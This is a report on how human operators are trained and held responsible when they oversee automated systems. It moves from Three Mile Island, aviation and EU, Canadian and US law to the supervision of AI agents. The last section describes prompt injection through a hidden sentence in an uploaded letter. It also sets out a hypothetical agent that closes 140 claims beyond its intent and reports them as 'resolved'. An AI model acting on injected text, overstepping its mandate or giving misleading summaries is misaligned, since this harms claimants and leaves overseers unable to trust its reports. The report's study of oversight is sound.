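The operators were also watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. Their training had taught them not to let it fill up, so when the level rose, they cut the emergency cooling, which had started automatically, from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, published later that year, concluded that the reactor core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the emergency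 cooling alone, even with the valve stuck open.

More than 100 alarms went off early in the Three Mile Island accident, and operators could not silence the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. But the pressure was falling while the water level rose, and someone who understood the system well might have realised that water was escaping. The Kemeny Commission criticised the training for putting too little emphasis on the principles of reactor safety.

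This is better evidence for the technical view than the laboratory studies of process control, in which teaching principles made little difference. The results may differ because people in the laboratory had sound procedures to follow. At Three Mile Island, the emergency procedure for a stuck valve didn't state that water would keep escaping until the operators closed a second valve. Operators with a faulty procedure have to rely on their own understanding. But the Commission was judging a single accident and had no comparison group of operators who knew more theory.

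The operators had passed their exams, and the plant's training met the standard of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. Its candidates scored above the national average, but a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still qualify with a good enough average. The simulator they trained on could not show the water level rising while pressure fell. According to a history by the NRC, operators had been able since 1973 to renew their licences after training on simulators that reproduced a plant's "general operating characteristics", which prepares them poorly for an unusual combination of faults.

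Other people knew about this combination. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators also interfered with the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at only 9% power, and someone closed the second valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned in a memo that the same event at full power could damage the fuel. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator passed the warnings on to the people running the reactors.

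### How nuclear training changed

The Kemeny Commission recommended accredited training institutions and a rule that candidates must pass every part of the exam. It also wanted operators to train regularly on simulators, and their licences to depend on how they performed. Within nine months of the accident, the industry had set up its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* by the NEI, the industry's trade association. From May 1980, under the NRC's *Task I.A.2*, a company's most senior management had to certify each applicant for an operator's licence. The NRC's *Task I.A.4* aimed to make simulators more realistic and to include accidents in which several things go wrong at once.

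*Training recommendations for ERG-based emergency operating procedures* describes how many plants also replaced procedures organised by event with procedures organised by symptom. A procedure for "stuck valve" is useful only to an operator who already knows that the valve has stuck, whereas one that begins with "pressure is falling" helps an operator who can see the drop but doesn't know its cause, as happened at Three Mile Island. Similarly, in a benefits office, instructions headed "if most of this week's flags come from one district" would help a caseworker more than instructions headed "if the software is biased".

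The NRC later proposed that each company should work out what a job required and train people for it, and that the NRC should judge whether the programme worked. Industry groups protested, partly because INPO had already spent years and a lot of money on its own accreditation scheme. Even soon after a serious accident, the industry and its regulator disagreed about who should decide what counts as competent.

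The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes "sweeping changes" in training, emergency planning and control-room design. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much safety has improved because of better training.

### Teaching crews to speak up

In December 1978 a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The flight engineer saw that fuel was running low and mentioned it, but not forcefully enough to make the captain land. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. American accident investigators recommended teaching captains to involve their crews in decisions and other crew members to be assertive.

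In several earlier accidents, too, the crew could fly well but didn't share information or question the captain. NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United started a course in 1981. Airlines later called this training crew resource management (CRM). The "resources" are all the people, equipment and information a crew can use. American and European regulators made CRM training compulsory for airlines in the 1990s.

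Early courses borrowed heavily from management seminars and focused on personality, and some pilots dismissed them as charm school. Later courses taught specific actions. A captain learns to brief the crew before departure and ask them to point out mistakes. A first officer with a concern learns to get the captain's attention, state the problem, suggest what to do and ask for a response. If the captain ignores her, she becomes more direct. Crews also practise dividing up the work, so that one pilot keeps flying the plane while the other deals with a fault.

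Airline crews train together in a simulator, on a complete flight in which something goes wrong, and afterwards discuss how they handled it. European researchers developed a system called NOTECHS for rating pilots under four headings: cooperation, leadership and management, situation awareness (knowing what is going on and what may happen next) and decision-making. An instructor can note whether a first officer mentioned the fuel, how clearly she did so and what the captain did about it, without having to guess whether she has an assertive personality.

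Crew resource management (CRM) is the best-developed attempt to teach and assess social competence among operators, and it shows that such competence can be tested. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of CRM training in *Team Training in the Skies* (2001). Participants generally liked the training, learned from it and changed their behaviour, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether it made flying safer. In 2006, Salas and colleagues reviewed 28 newer evaluations, including some from outside aviation. The results for learning and behaviour were mixed, and the effect on safety was still unknown.

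Accidents are too rare to show whether CRM prevents them. If an airline had one serious accident every 20 years and CRM halved the risk, a researcher who watched it for a decade before the training and a decade after might well see no accidents. Evaluators therefore measure behaviour in simulators, where pilots know that someone is assessing them. Robert Helmreich, a longtime CRM researcher, and his colleagues also found that improved attitudes tend to slip without refresher training and that a few pilots never accept CRM.

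Airlines train both captains and first officers, and tell them that speaking up is part of the job. The Polish counsellors would have gained much less from an assertiveness course, because their managers had not agreed to listen. So the evidence from crew resource management (CRM) supports training the people who receive objections as well as those who make them. It doesn't show that an individual operator who learns about her institution will catch more errors.

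### The software Boeing didn't explain

A crew can't discuss a system that none of them has heard of. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it was too high. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading made the software push the nose down repeatedly. Kahn and colleagues note that Boeing had not communicated the change well to pilots. This may have broken one of the company's own principles, designing for what pilots already knew from training and experience.

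The pilots on the first flight could not have learned about MCAS from their manual, because Boeing had left out any explanation of it. The technical view is right here in a practical sense, because the pilots needed to know that the software existed, which sensor it used and how to stop it. All of this would fit on one page. Kieras reached a similar conclusion with his control panel, where knowing how the controls connected to the parts helped more than knowing general principles.

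But knowing about MCAS was neither strictly necessary nor enough to land safely. The evening before the first crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They didn't know about MCAS either, but they switched off the motor that was moving the nose and landed safely. By the time of the second crash, Boeing and the regulator had told airlines how to respond. The crew in that crash also switched off the motor, but they couldn't turn the control wheel by hand at the speed they were flying, and switched the motor back on. American accident investigators found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed pilots would when it assessed the danger.

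Boeing had a commercial reason to keep quiet about MCAS. It was competing with a new Airbus model, and airlines would save money if their existing 737 pilots could fly the MAX without simulator training. According to a 2020 report by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of $1 million per plane if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required such training. A Boeing pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and FAA officials agreed without knowing that Boeing had made the software more powerful. The FAA had also delegated much of the plane's certification work to Boeing's own employees.

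The pilots therefore lacked technical knowledge for an institutional reason. They could hardly have discovered that reason themselves, because the contract and the exchanges with the regulator weren't public. Teaching pilots to be curious about commercial pressure would have been a weaker defence than making Boeing disclose the software and change its design. When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required a redesign and simulator training.

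### Two ways to run air defence

The US Army's ground-based Patriot system and the US Navy's ship-based Aegis system detect incoming aircraft and missiles and can shoot them down. Both can identify a target, recommend firing, or fire on their own unless a person stops them. Kahn and colleagues compare them because the equipment works in much the same way but the Army and Navy organised their crews differently.

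| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Official preference | Automatic firing mode as the default, in 2002 guidance | Decisions by the crew |
| How crews worked or trained | Training that critics said relied on rote drills | Several qualified sailors involved in identifying a target |
| Attitude to the equipment | Trust the system and react quickly | A 1991 manual warned that identification equipment might be faulty |
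| Accident | Three friendly-fire incidents in 2003, with three deaths | A civilian airliner shot down in 1988, with nearly 300 deaths |

The Army had a serious reason for its preference, since a crew may have only seconds to respond to a ballistic missile. But in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was not in fully automatic mode, and an operator confirmed a target that the system had wrongly identified. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher's conclusion that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff is in practice a fully automatic one. That also describes the Polish profiling tool, although the counsellors had different reasons for not changing its results.

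In the Aegis accident, by contrast, the crew made the mistake. The crew of the USS Vincennes was already fighting Iranian ships and expected an attack. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. Teaching operators to doubt the system can't prevent this kind of error.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisations can make automation bias more or less likely through their rules, staffing and training. The comparison makes this plausible, and it clearly shows that two organisations can use similar equipment differently. It can't show which approach is safer without figures for how many targets each system had handled and how many mistakes the crews had prevented. The two forces also faced different threats, and in its review of Patriot the Pentagon blamed displays and software as well as the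 way the Army operated the system. The Navy manual appeared three years after the Vincennes accident, so it isn't evidence of what that crew had learned.

### What offices and software teams can borrow

Pilots often see the result of a mistake within seconds, whereas a caseworker who wrongly clears a claim may never find out. Her office therefore has to create feedback, for instance by having someone investigate a sample of her decisions and tell her the results.

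Most claims can wait an hour, which gives her one advantage over a pilot. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. She loses this advantage if her office sets a target of 12 minutes per case.

Practice without the software is also easier to arrange at a desk than in the air. The benefits office could mix unflagged claims into the queue and hide the flags on four of the caseworker's 40 claims each day. Over 20 working days, she would decide 80 claims on her own judgement. The office could also use these claims to find out whether that judgement was getting worse, but it would have to combine results from many people, since the Polish researchers needed more than 1,400 examinations to detect a fall of six percentage points. Working unaided can also mean missing things, as the less experienced Norwegian doctors found fewer polyps without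 AI than with it. An office should therefore have someone check the unaided decisions before they affect anyone.

A software team can rehearse a failure in a copy of its system, with its automated tools switched off. The rehearsal should include several simultaneous faults and some misleading signals. The simulator used to train the Three Mile Island operators left these out, which made it much less useful.

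Few office workers need a licence to use a scoring system, so usually nobody outside the organisation checks whether they are competent. An employer can set its own test, and should require a pass in every essential part. A caseworker who scores 95% on error rates and 40% on what to do with a doubtful flag averages 67.5%, but she isn't ready to handle doubtful flags alone.

Airlines and nuclear plants also have organised ways to learn from one another's mistakes, which offices usually lack. Suppose a caseworker in one town finds that the software treats a blank address as suspicious, and reports it to the supplier. If the supplier fixes that office's copy and tells nobody else, caseworkers in every other town go unwarned, as the Three Mile Island operators did after Davis-Besse. A contract could require the supplier to tell all its customers about such faults within a few days.

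## Who do laws and guidance make responsible for competence?

Pilots and reactor operators have to show an outside authority that they are competent. For automated decisions in welfare offices, hospitals and banks, lawmakers have mostly made employers responsible for their staff's competence and let employers decide what competent staff need to know.

### AI literacy in European law

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on two main kinds of organisation. A provider develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer uses the system in its work. A company that sells fraud-scoring software is a provider, and the benefits office that buys it is a deployer. "Operator" is the Act's collective term for these organisations and others such as importers. A caseworker who checks flags therefore isn't an operator in the legal sense, and the duties belong to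 her employer and the seller.

Article 3(56) of the AI Act, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow providers, deployers and affected people to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of the opportunities, risks and possible harm. This definition fits either a technical or a socio-technical view of operator literacy, because a course on machine learning and a session on how claimants appeal could both help people deploy a system in an informed way. It doesn't mention error rates, overrides or pressure on staff.

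The Act covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs, and its introductory text excludes systems that merely follow rules written by people. It would probably have exempted the Polish profiling tool, which added up points from a table, and a European version of Robodebt, which averaged people's incomes. The Act therefore doesn't help staff who work with simple but harmful software.

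### From "ensure" to "support"

From February 2025, Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who used AI on their behalf, such as contractors. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that wording. Providers and deployers must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Both versions require them to consider what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect.

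Suppose the benefits office sends 20 caseworkers on a half-day course, and 12 of them still believe afterwards that 90% of flags are correct. Under the old wording, a regulator could have argued that the office had not reached a sufficient level, and the office could have replied that it had done its best. Under the new wording, the office has probably complied by running the course.

The amended article also requires the European Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives to recommend common objectives. Lawmakers suggest that the Commission and member states draw on existing European frameworks, and they name two as examples. One of these, the AILit Framework, is for primary and secondary schools, so it is unlikely to cover what a fraud investigator should know.

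*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that employers don't need standardised courses, outside certificates or an AI officer. It suggests that staff first learn the basics of data and AI, then the technology, risks and legal status of the systems they use, and finally train for their particular role. This is closer to the technical view, with some law added. The role training could include how to override a result, but the regulator doesn't mention it.

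The Bundesnetzagentur also recommends recording what each course covered, how long it lasted and who attended. It warns that poor AI literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, especially if somebody is harmed. The records would help an employer defend itself, but they don't show whether the people who attended can interpret a flag. The regulator also advises evaluating whether the training met its objectives. This is more useful, because the benefits office would then have to find out whether the 12 caseworkers can interpret flags.

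### Was weakening Article 4 a mistake?

The Commission's original draft, from November 2025, would have replaced the employers' duty with a request that the Commission and member states encourage AI literacy. Europe's data protection authorities recommended keeping the duty, and the final text keeps it in a weaker form.

Lawmakers justified the weaker form mainly by the burden of complying with the strict one. The European Union cites businesses and others who said that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation, and data indicating that it burdened smaller firms in particular. It adds that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not the law threatens sanctions. The complaint about suitability is reasonable because Article 4 applies to every AI system. A bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot had the same duty as a hospital, and neither had a definition of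 "sufficient" to follow.

The case against the change is that a duty is hard to enforce when it doesn't specify a level of competence. The law is needed only for employers who don't already make training a priority, and they can now comply by doing very little. Lawmakers could have helped the bakery by exempting low-risk uses while keeping a required level for hospitals and benefits offices.

The change in wording probably matters less than either side suggests. The old duty required organisations to act only to their "best extent" and set no test. In most of the experiments on short lessons about AI, people became no better at rejecting wrong advice, so a law that guaranteed everyone such a lesson might not have prevented many mistakes. But the same regulation postponed the Act's stronger duties on human oversight, so for now the weakened Article 4 is the Act's main rule about what staff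 know.

### The stronger duties, and when they start

These duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used for listed sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for benefits. The benefits office's software would probably count as high-risk.

Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

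- understand its capacities and limitations and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse an output
- stop the system safely

Most of this is knowledge of behaviour and procedural knowledge. The item on automation bias is weak, because a provider might try to satisfy it with an on-screen warning, and warnings have worked poorly in experiments. Providers must also state the system's accuracy, and any known circumstances that could reduce it, in the instructions. The caseworker could then look up how often her software flags false claims and honest ones, but she would still need the office's own estimate of how many claims are false to work out how many flags are correct.

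Article 26 of the EU AI Act makes employers that deploy AI systems responsible for assigning oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is the closest the Act comes to the socio-technical view, because an employer can't meet the requirement with training alone. If managers forbid caseworkers to override the system, for example, even an expert caseworker lacks the necessary authority.

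The word "necessary" is open to interpretation. Osborne Clarke's text of Article 26 also lets deployers organise their own resources when implementing oversight, and it sets no minimum time for a review. A lawyer could argue that a caseworker with 12 minutes per claim lacks the necessary support, but no court can decide this until the duty applies. The Act allows member states to adopt, and unions to negotiate, rules that protect workers better, so a collective agreement could set a minimum time per case.

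Articles 14 and 26 were due to take effect for the listed uses in August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that installs its software in November 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before Article 26 applies.

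Data protection law fills part of this gap. European regulators explained in 2018 guidelines that a person's involvement in a decision counts only if that person has the authority and competence to change it. An employer who assigns an untrained clerk to approve every result may therefore be making fully automated decisions, which the law restricts.

### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions. It applies even to systems that follow fixed rules, so it would cover a Canadian counterpart of the Polish profiling tool. The senior official in charge of a programme must train staff in the system's design, function and implementation well enough for them to review, explain and oversee it.

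The amount of training required depends on how serious and lasting the system's effects could be, rated on four levels. Staff need no training at Level I, where effects are brief and reversible, and only documentation at Level II. At Level III they must complete a course. At Level IV, where the effects are irreversible, they must repeat it, and the department needs a way to verify that they have done so. At the top two levels a person must also make the final decision. This scale deals with the bakery problem better than Article 4 does, but no level requires the department to verify that staff can do the job.

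The White House budget office issued a memorandum on AI to federal agencies in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must make sure its operators have enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret and act on its output and manage the risks. The training should be repeated and specific to the product. The memorandum improves on Article 4 by requiring assessment, although each agency sets its own standard and its chief AI officer can waive the requirement in some circumstances. It doesn't bind counties such as Allegheny, where the child protection hotline is a local service.

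The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Under item Map 3.4, an organisation defines, assesses and documents how it makes sure that operators are proficient with a system's performance and trustworthiness. This proficiency is mainly knowledge of how the system behaves. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how proficient its operators must be, so a benefits office could take Map 3.4 as a reminder to test its operators but would have to write the questions itself.

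### What should operator training contain?

The most detailed official answer comes from the EDPS. It isn't binding, but it covers simple rule-based systems as well as AI. At a minimum, it recommends that organisations teach operators:

- roughly how the system works, and what it can and can't do
- examples of its failures, and how to respond to the most common ones
- the actions expected of them, such as approving or rejecting a result and giving reasons
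- the tools for correcting the system or taking back control
- the purpose of the human check, including which kind of error does more harm
- criteria for a good decision when there is no objectively right answer

The training should also suit people with different levels of experience. The EDPS suggests that operators might record their own judgement before seeing the system's, when time allows. If a caseworker often changes her conclusion after seeing a flag, her office can use these records to check whether the flags improve her judgement or replace it.

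The purpose of the check is important and easy to leave out. The Polish counsellors who used overrides against homeless clients knew how to make them but misunderstood what they were for.

The table shows how each law or guideline treats the four kinds of knowledge.

| | Who must act | Mechanism | Behaviour | Procedural | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 4 | Providers and deployers | Left open | Risks and possible harm | Left open | Not mentioned |
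| EU, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers design, deployers assign staff | Only as far as needed | Yes | Yes | No, but staff must have authority and support |
| Canada's directive | Senior official in charge | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| US memorandum | Federal agencies | Not specified | Yes | Yes | No |
| NIST, Map 3.4 | Any organisation, voluntarily | Not specified | Yes | Partly | No |
| EDPS training list | Organisations that use the system | In outline | Yes | Yes | Only the purpose of the check |

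None of these laws or guidance documents asks employers to teach operators what the organisation rewards or what happens to people who object. That may be sensible, because a counsellor whose manager forbids overrides would benefit more from a rule against forbidding them than from training about the manager's behaviour. But the employer who must give operators the authority to override is usually also the one who set their target, so such a rule depends on someone outside the organisation checking that it is followed.

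### Should the law rely on individuals at all?

Green, who doubts that people can reliably oversee algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that these policies fail to protect people and also do harm, because they let a government adopt a faulty algorithm by promising that a human will check it, then blame that human when something goes wrong.

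Green wants institutions to do more before anyone uses an algorithm. An agency would first have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve the plan. The benefits office, for instance, might have to test caseworkers on claims with known answers and publish how many wrong flags they caught. If they caught hardly any, the office couldn't count their review as a safeguard.

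This would have exposed the weakness of the Polish arrangement quickly, because a trial with five-minute interviews would have found few corrections. But it would slow down useful systems. In the Colorado trial, children whose caseworkers could see a risk score had fewer hospital admissions for injuries, so each year of delay could also do harm. Approval before launch can't detect faults that appear later, when the software changes or different kinds of people apply. The EDPS takes a middle position. It wants public evaluation and approval to accompany human oversight, and would ban systems that violate fundamental rights instead of asking a reviewer to catch the violations.

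Johann Laux, a researcher at the University of Oxford, starts from the idea that democracies earn trust by planning for officials to be mistaken or self-interested. He calls the equivalent for AI "institutionalised distrust". The EDPS summarises his six principles, which would mean something like this in a benefits office:

- **Justification:** the office publishes its reasons for using the software.
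- **Periodic mandates:** the people who audit it serve fixed terms, so that they don't grow too close to its managers.
- **Collective decisions:** more than one person takes part in overseeing the software.
- **Limited competence:** no single body controls all the oversight.
- **Accountability:** a claimant can challenge the result in court.
- **Transparency:** the office discloses how its human checks work and how well they have done in tests.

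Only the principle of collective decisions would change the caseworker's daily work much. Suppose she and a colleague each miss 30% of wrong flags. If they review claims separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. If the colleague sees her decision first and tends to agree with it, he might catch just a third of the wrong flags she missed, so 20% would get through. Separate reviews catch more wrong flags but take a lot of time. At 12 minutes per review, the five reviewers would need about 67 working days to review 6,700 claims twice, compared with about 34 to review them once.

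The AI Act requires checks by two competent people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Each must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

Two reviewers also don't help if they share the same bias. The EDPS notes research suggesting that institutionalised distrust might fail where an organisation's own norms are biased. Two recruiters who both believe their job is to protect the company's interests may approve the same unfair result, so the courts and outside auditors Laux describes are probably more valuable than a second reviewer from the same organisation.

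### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. The person is usually the nearest operator, who may have had little control over what happened. Blaming them protects the system and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

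The legal aftermath of the Uber crash in Arizona partly fits this description. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable for the pedestrian's death. They charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She deserved some blame for watching television instead of the road, but Uber also deserved blame for choosing to put only one person in a car that rarely required her to intervene.

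Training requirements could make this worse. If a caseworker clears a false claim, her office can produce a record that she attended a course on automation bias and argue that she should have known better. The record would also help her if it included the 12-minute target and the number of claims she had that day. The EDPS recommends that organisations investigate the whole arrangement after a failure. If a controller misses a critical alert, for example, the organisation should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could handle.

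Operators are sometimes at fault too. A radiologist who approves 200 scans without opening them has done something wrong, however badly the hospital has organised her shift. A fair inquiry has to find out whether a competent and conscientious person in her position would have caught the error.

### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues propose dividing oversight into at least three layers, with different people in each. In real-time oversight, someone checks individual results and corrects them before they do harm. In systemic oversight, people look at many cases over weeks or months, and can retrain the system or change how staff use it. In compliance oversight, officials enforce laws and contracts. At each layer, people monitor what is happening, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene.

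In their head-scan example, the software highlights possible bleeding in the brain, gives a probability and moves urgent cases up the queue.

| Layer | Who | What they can notice | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reading the scan | A harmless calcium deposit marked as a bleed | Ignore the mark and write the correct report |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers | More errors after a change of scanner | Retrain, restrict or suspend the software |
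| Compliance | Compliance officers, accreditation bodies and regulators | Use on patients for whom nobody approved the software | Order changes or withdraw approval |

People at each layer need different knowledge. The radiologist has to know anatomy and the software's typical mistakes. The systemic team needs statistics and some understanding of how the software works, so that it can tell a faulty update from a chance run of errors. Compliance officers need to know which uses the software is approved for. Dividing the knowledge this way is more realistic than listing competencies for one ideal operator, because nobody has to know everything.

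Operators may also have more than one role. A radiologist who corrects a report and then tells the safety team about a pattern of errors contributes to two layers. The AI Act divides duties similarly. Article 14 mostly concerns the person checking results, while Article 26 also requires the hospital to monitor the system, suspend it if it may be dangerous, and tell the supplier and the authorities. A supplier that finds its system doesn't comply must correct it and inform the organisations using it, the kind of warning the Three Mile Island operators never received.

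### Testing the layers on a faulty scanner

Suppose ten radiologists read 1,000 head scans a month, 50 of which show bleeding. Their software misses 10% of the bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of the other scans. Then the hospital buys a new scanner whose images differ slightly from those in the training data, and the software starts missing 20% of the bleeds.

| Per month | Old scanner | New scanner |
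|---|---|---|
| Bleeds flagged | 45 | 40 |
| Bleeds missed by the software | 5 | 10 |
| False flags | About 48 | About 48 |
| All flags | About 93 | About 88 |

No single radiologist could detect this change. Each sees about five bleeds a month, and even with the old scanner had about a 40% chance of seeing the software miss at least one in a given month. Even a radiologist well trained to understand drift would see too few cases to recognise it.

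The systemic team can pool the results. With the old scanner, ten or more misses would occur in only about one month in 40, so the team should investigate after one such month and would have little doubt after a second that something had changed. This is a strong argument for the layers, and against any law that makes the person checking each case solely responsible for protecting patients.

But the team can count a missed bleed only if somebody finds it. If the radiologists don't report their disagreements with the software, the team sees only that the total number of flags has fallen from about 93 to 88, well within normal monthly variation. If the radiologists do report disagreements but trust the software and overlook half of the bleeds it misses, they will report five misses a month, the number the team would expect from the old scanner and attentive staff, while five other patients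 go home with an undetected bleed.

The team could have an expert reread a random sample of the scans that the software did not flag. Those 912 scans contain ten bleeds, so a sample of 100 would contain only about one, and the expert would have to read many more to notice that the software had got worse. The EDPS also warns that sampling usually finds errors after a decision has taken effect, and that it doesn't help people whose cases aren't in the sample.

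Some faults affect particular groups of patients. A hospital needs data on ethnicity to check whether the software misses more bleeds in one ethnic group, and European law strictly protects such data. The European Union's 2026 amendments allow deployers, as an exception and subject to safeguards, to use this data to detect and correct bias, but they don't require anyone to check for bias.

### Organisations act through people

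The scanner example supports the most important reply to those who would rely on institutions, which is that institutions depend on competent people. Someone has to recognise a bleed on the scan, someone else has to recognise that ten misses are too many, and a third person has to be willing to switch the software off. Gaube and colleagues accept that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have the power to act. Green's proposal also depends on competent people, because a public body that reviews an agency's evidence needs members who can tell good evidence from bad.

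Institutions can change who needs which knowledge, but they can't remove the need for it. Every radiologist still has to be able to read a scan without the software and know where to report a disagreement. Only a few people need to understand drift, but the hospital should know who they are, because in a layered system each person can assume that someone else is watching. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they wrote down who did what and found this risk, because two people were officially responsible for the same oversight.

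Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to examples from hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and radiology, and found that this revealed overlooked problems. They did not measure whether hospitals that adopt the framework miss fewer bleeds. They also list dependence on the supplier as one of the constraints on systemic oversight. If only the supplier's staff can interpret the monthly figures, the hospital has to rely on the supplier's advice about whether to stop using the software.

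## What does a person supervising AI agents need to know?

The head-scan software gives a radiologist one result at a time, and nothing happens to the patient until someone acts on it. An AI agent carries out a task itself. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and a programming agent called Claude Code, found that software work accounted for almost half of the agent actions it sampled from its customers. Most of the evidence about supervising agents comes from programmers.

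### From checking a result to delegating a task

Suppose the benefits office has 600 claims with missing documents. It gives the caseworker an agent that can read files, write to claimants and update records. She tells it to "deal with the incomplete claims" and goes back to her flags. Six hours later, the agent reports that it has resolved 540 of them.

The report could be accurate and still leave out the most important fact. Perhaps 400 claimants sent their documents, and the agent closed the other 140 claims because those claimants hadn't replied by the afternoon. When the caseworker checks a fraud flag, she has the file in front of her, but here she has the agent's own summary of the several thousand steps it took.

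Her instruction also gave the agent authority to act. She meant for it to ask people for their documents, but "deal with" could cover closing claims, and the agent had the access to close them. A new colleague might have asked her first. She never had this problem with a fraud score, because the score doesn't depend on how she words a request.

The agent can also pick up instructions from the documents it reads. A claimant could upload a letter with a hidden sentence telling the agent to approve the claim, which is called prompt injection. In tests that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models with an automatic checker switched on, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model in a similar mode. The caseworker can't tell from the agent's report which documents influenced it, so she needs to know what it reads as well as what it can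 do.

### How long are the tasks?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it then fits a curve to show how an agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

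The 27 hours are how long the work would take a skilled person, and the agent may finish much sooner. The agent fails at half of the tasks of this length, so an operator who receives a report on one has good reason to check the work, and a lot of it to check.

The exact figure is less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% whatever the assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same is true of the newest tasks, a measured horizon of 27 hours could actually be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

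Ordinary work also seems to be harder for agents than benchmarks are. The commentator Ramez Naam compared estimates based on METR's benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their own companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that the METR-based horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The benefits office would therefore learn more from testing an agent on 50 of the office's old claims than from any published horizon.

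### How people supervise agents now

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's February study used logs to track how people's habits changed with experience.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user let every action through automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | About 9% |

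A turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic interprets the table as showing that users change strategy with experience. In its view, new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The news site The Decoder was less impressed, noting that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

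The interruptions are weak evidence of vigilance, because people interrupt for many reasons. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares hold for experienced users, they supplied context or a correction in only about 3% of turns. Turns without approval requests can also run longer, which leaves more time for an interruption even if the user is no more watchful.

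Newer data give more reason to doubt users' approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of action requests. Most of the actions are harmless, so that rate could be reasonable. The company therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing the text of one request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

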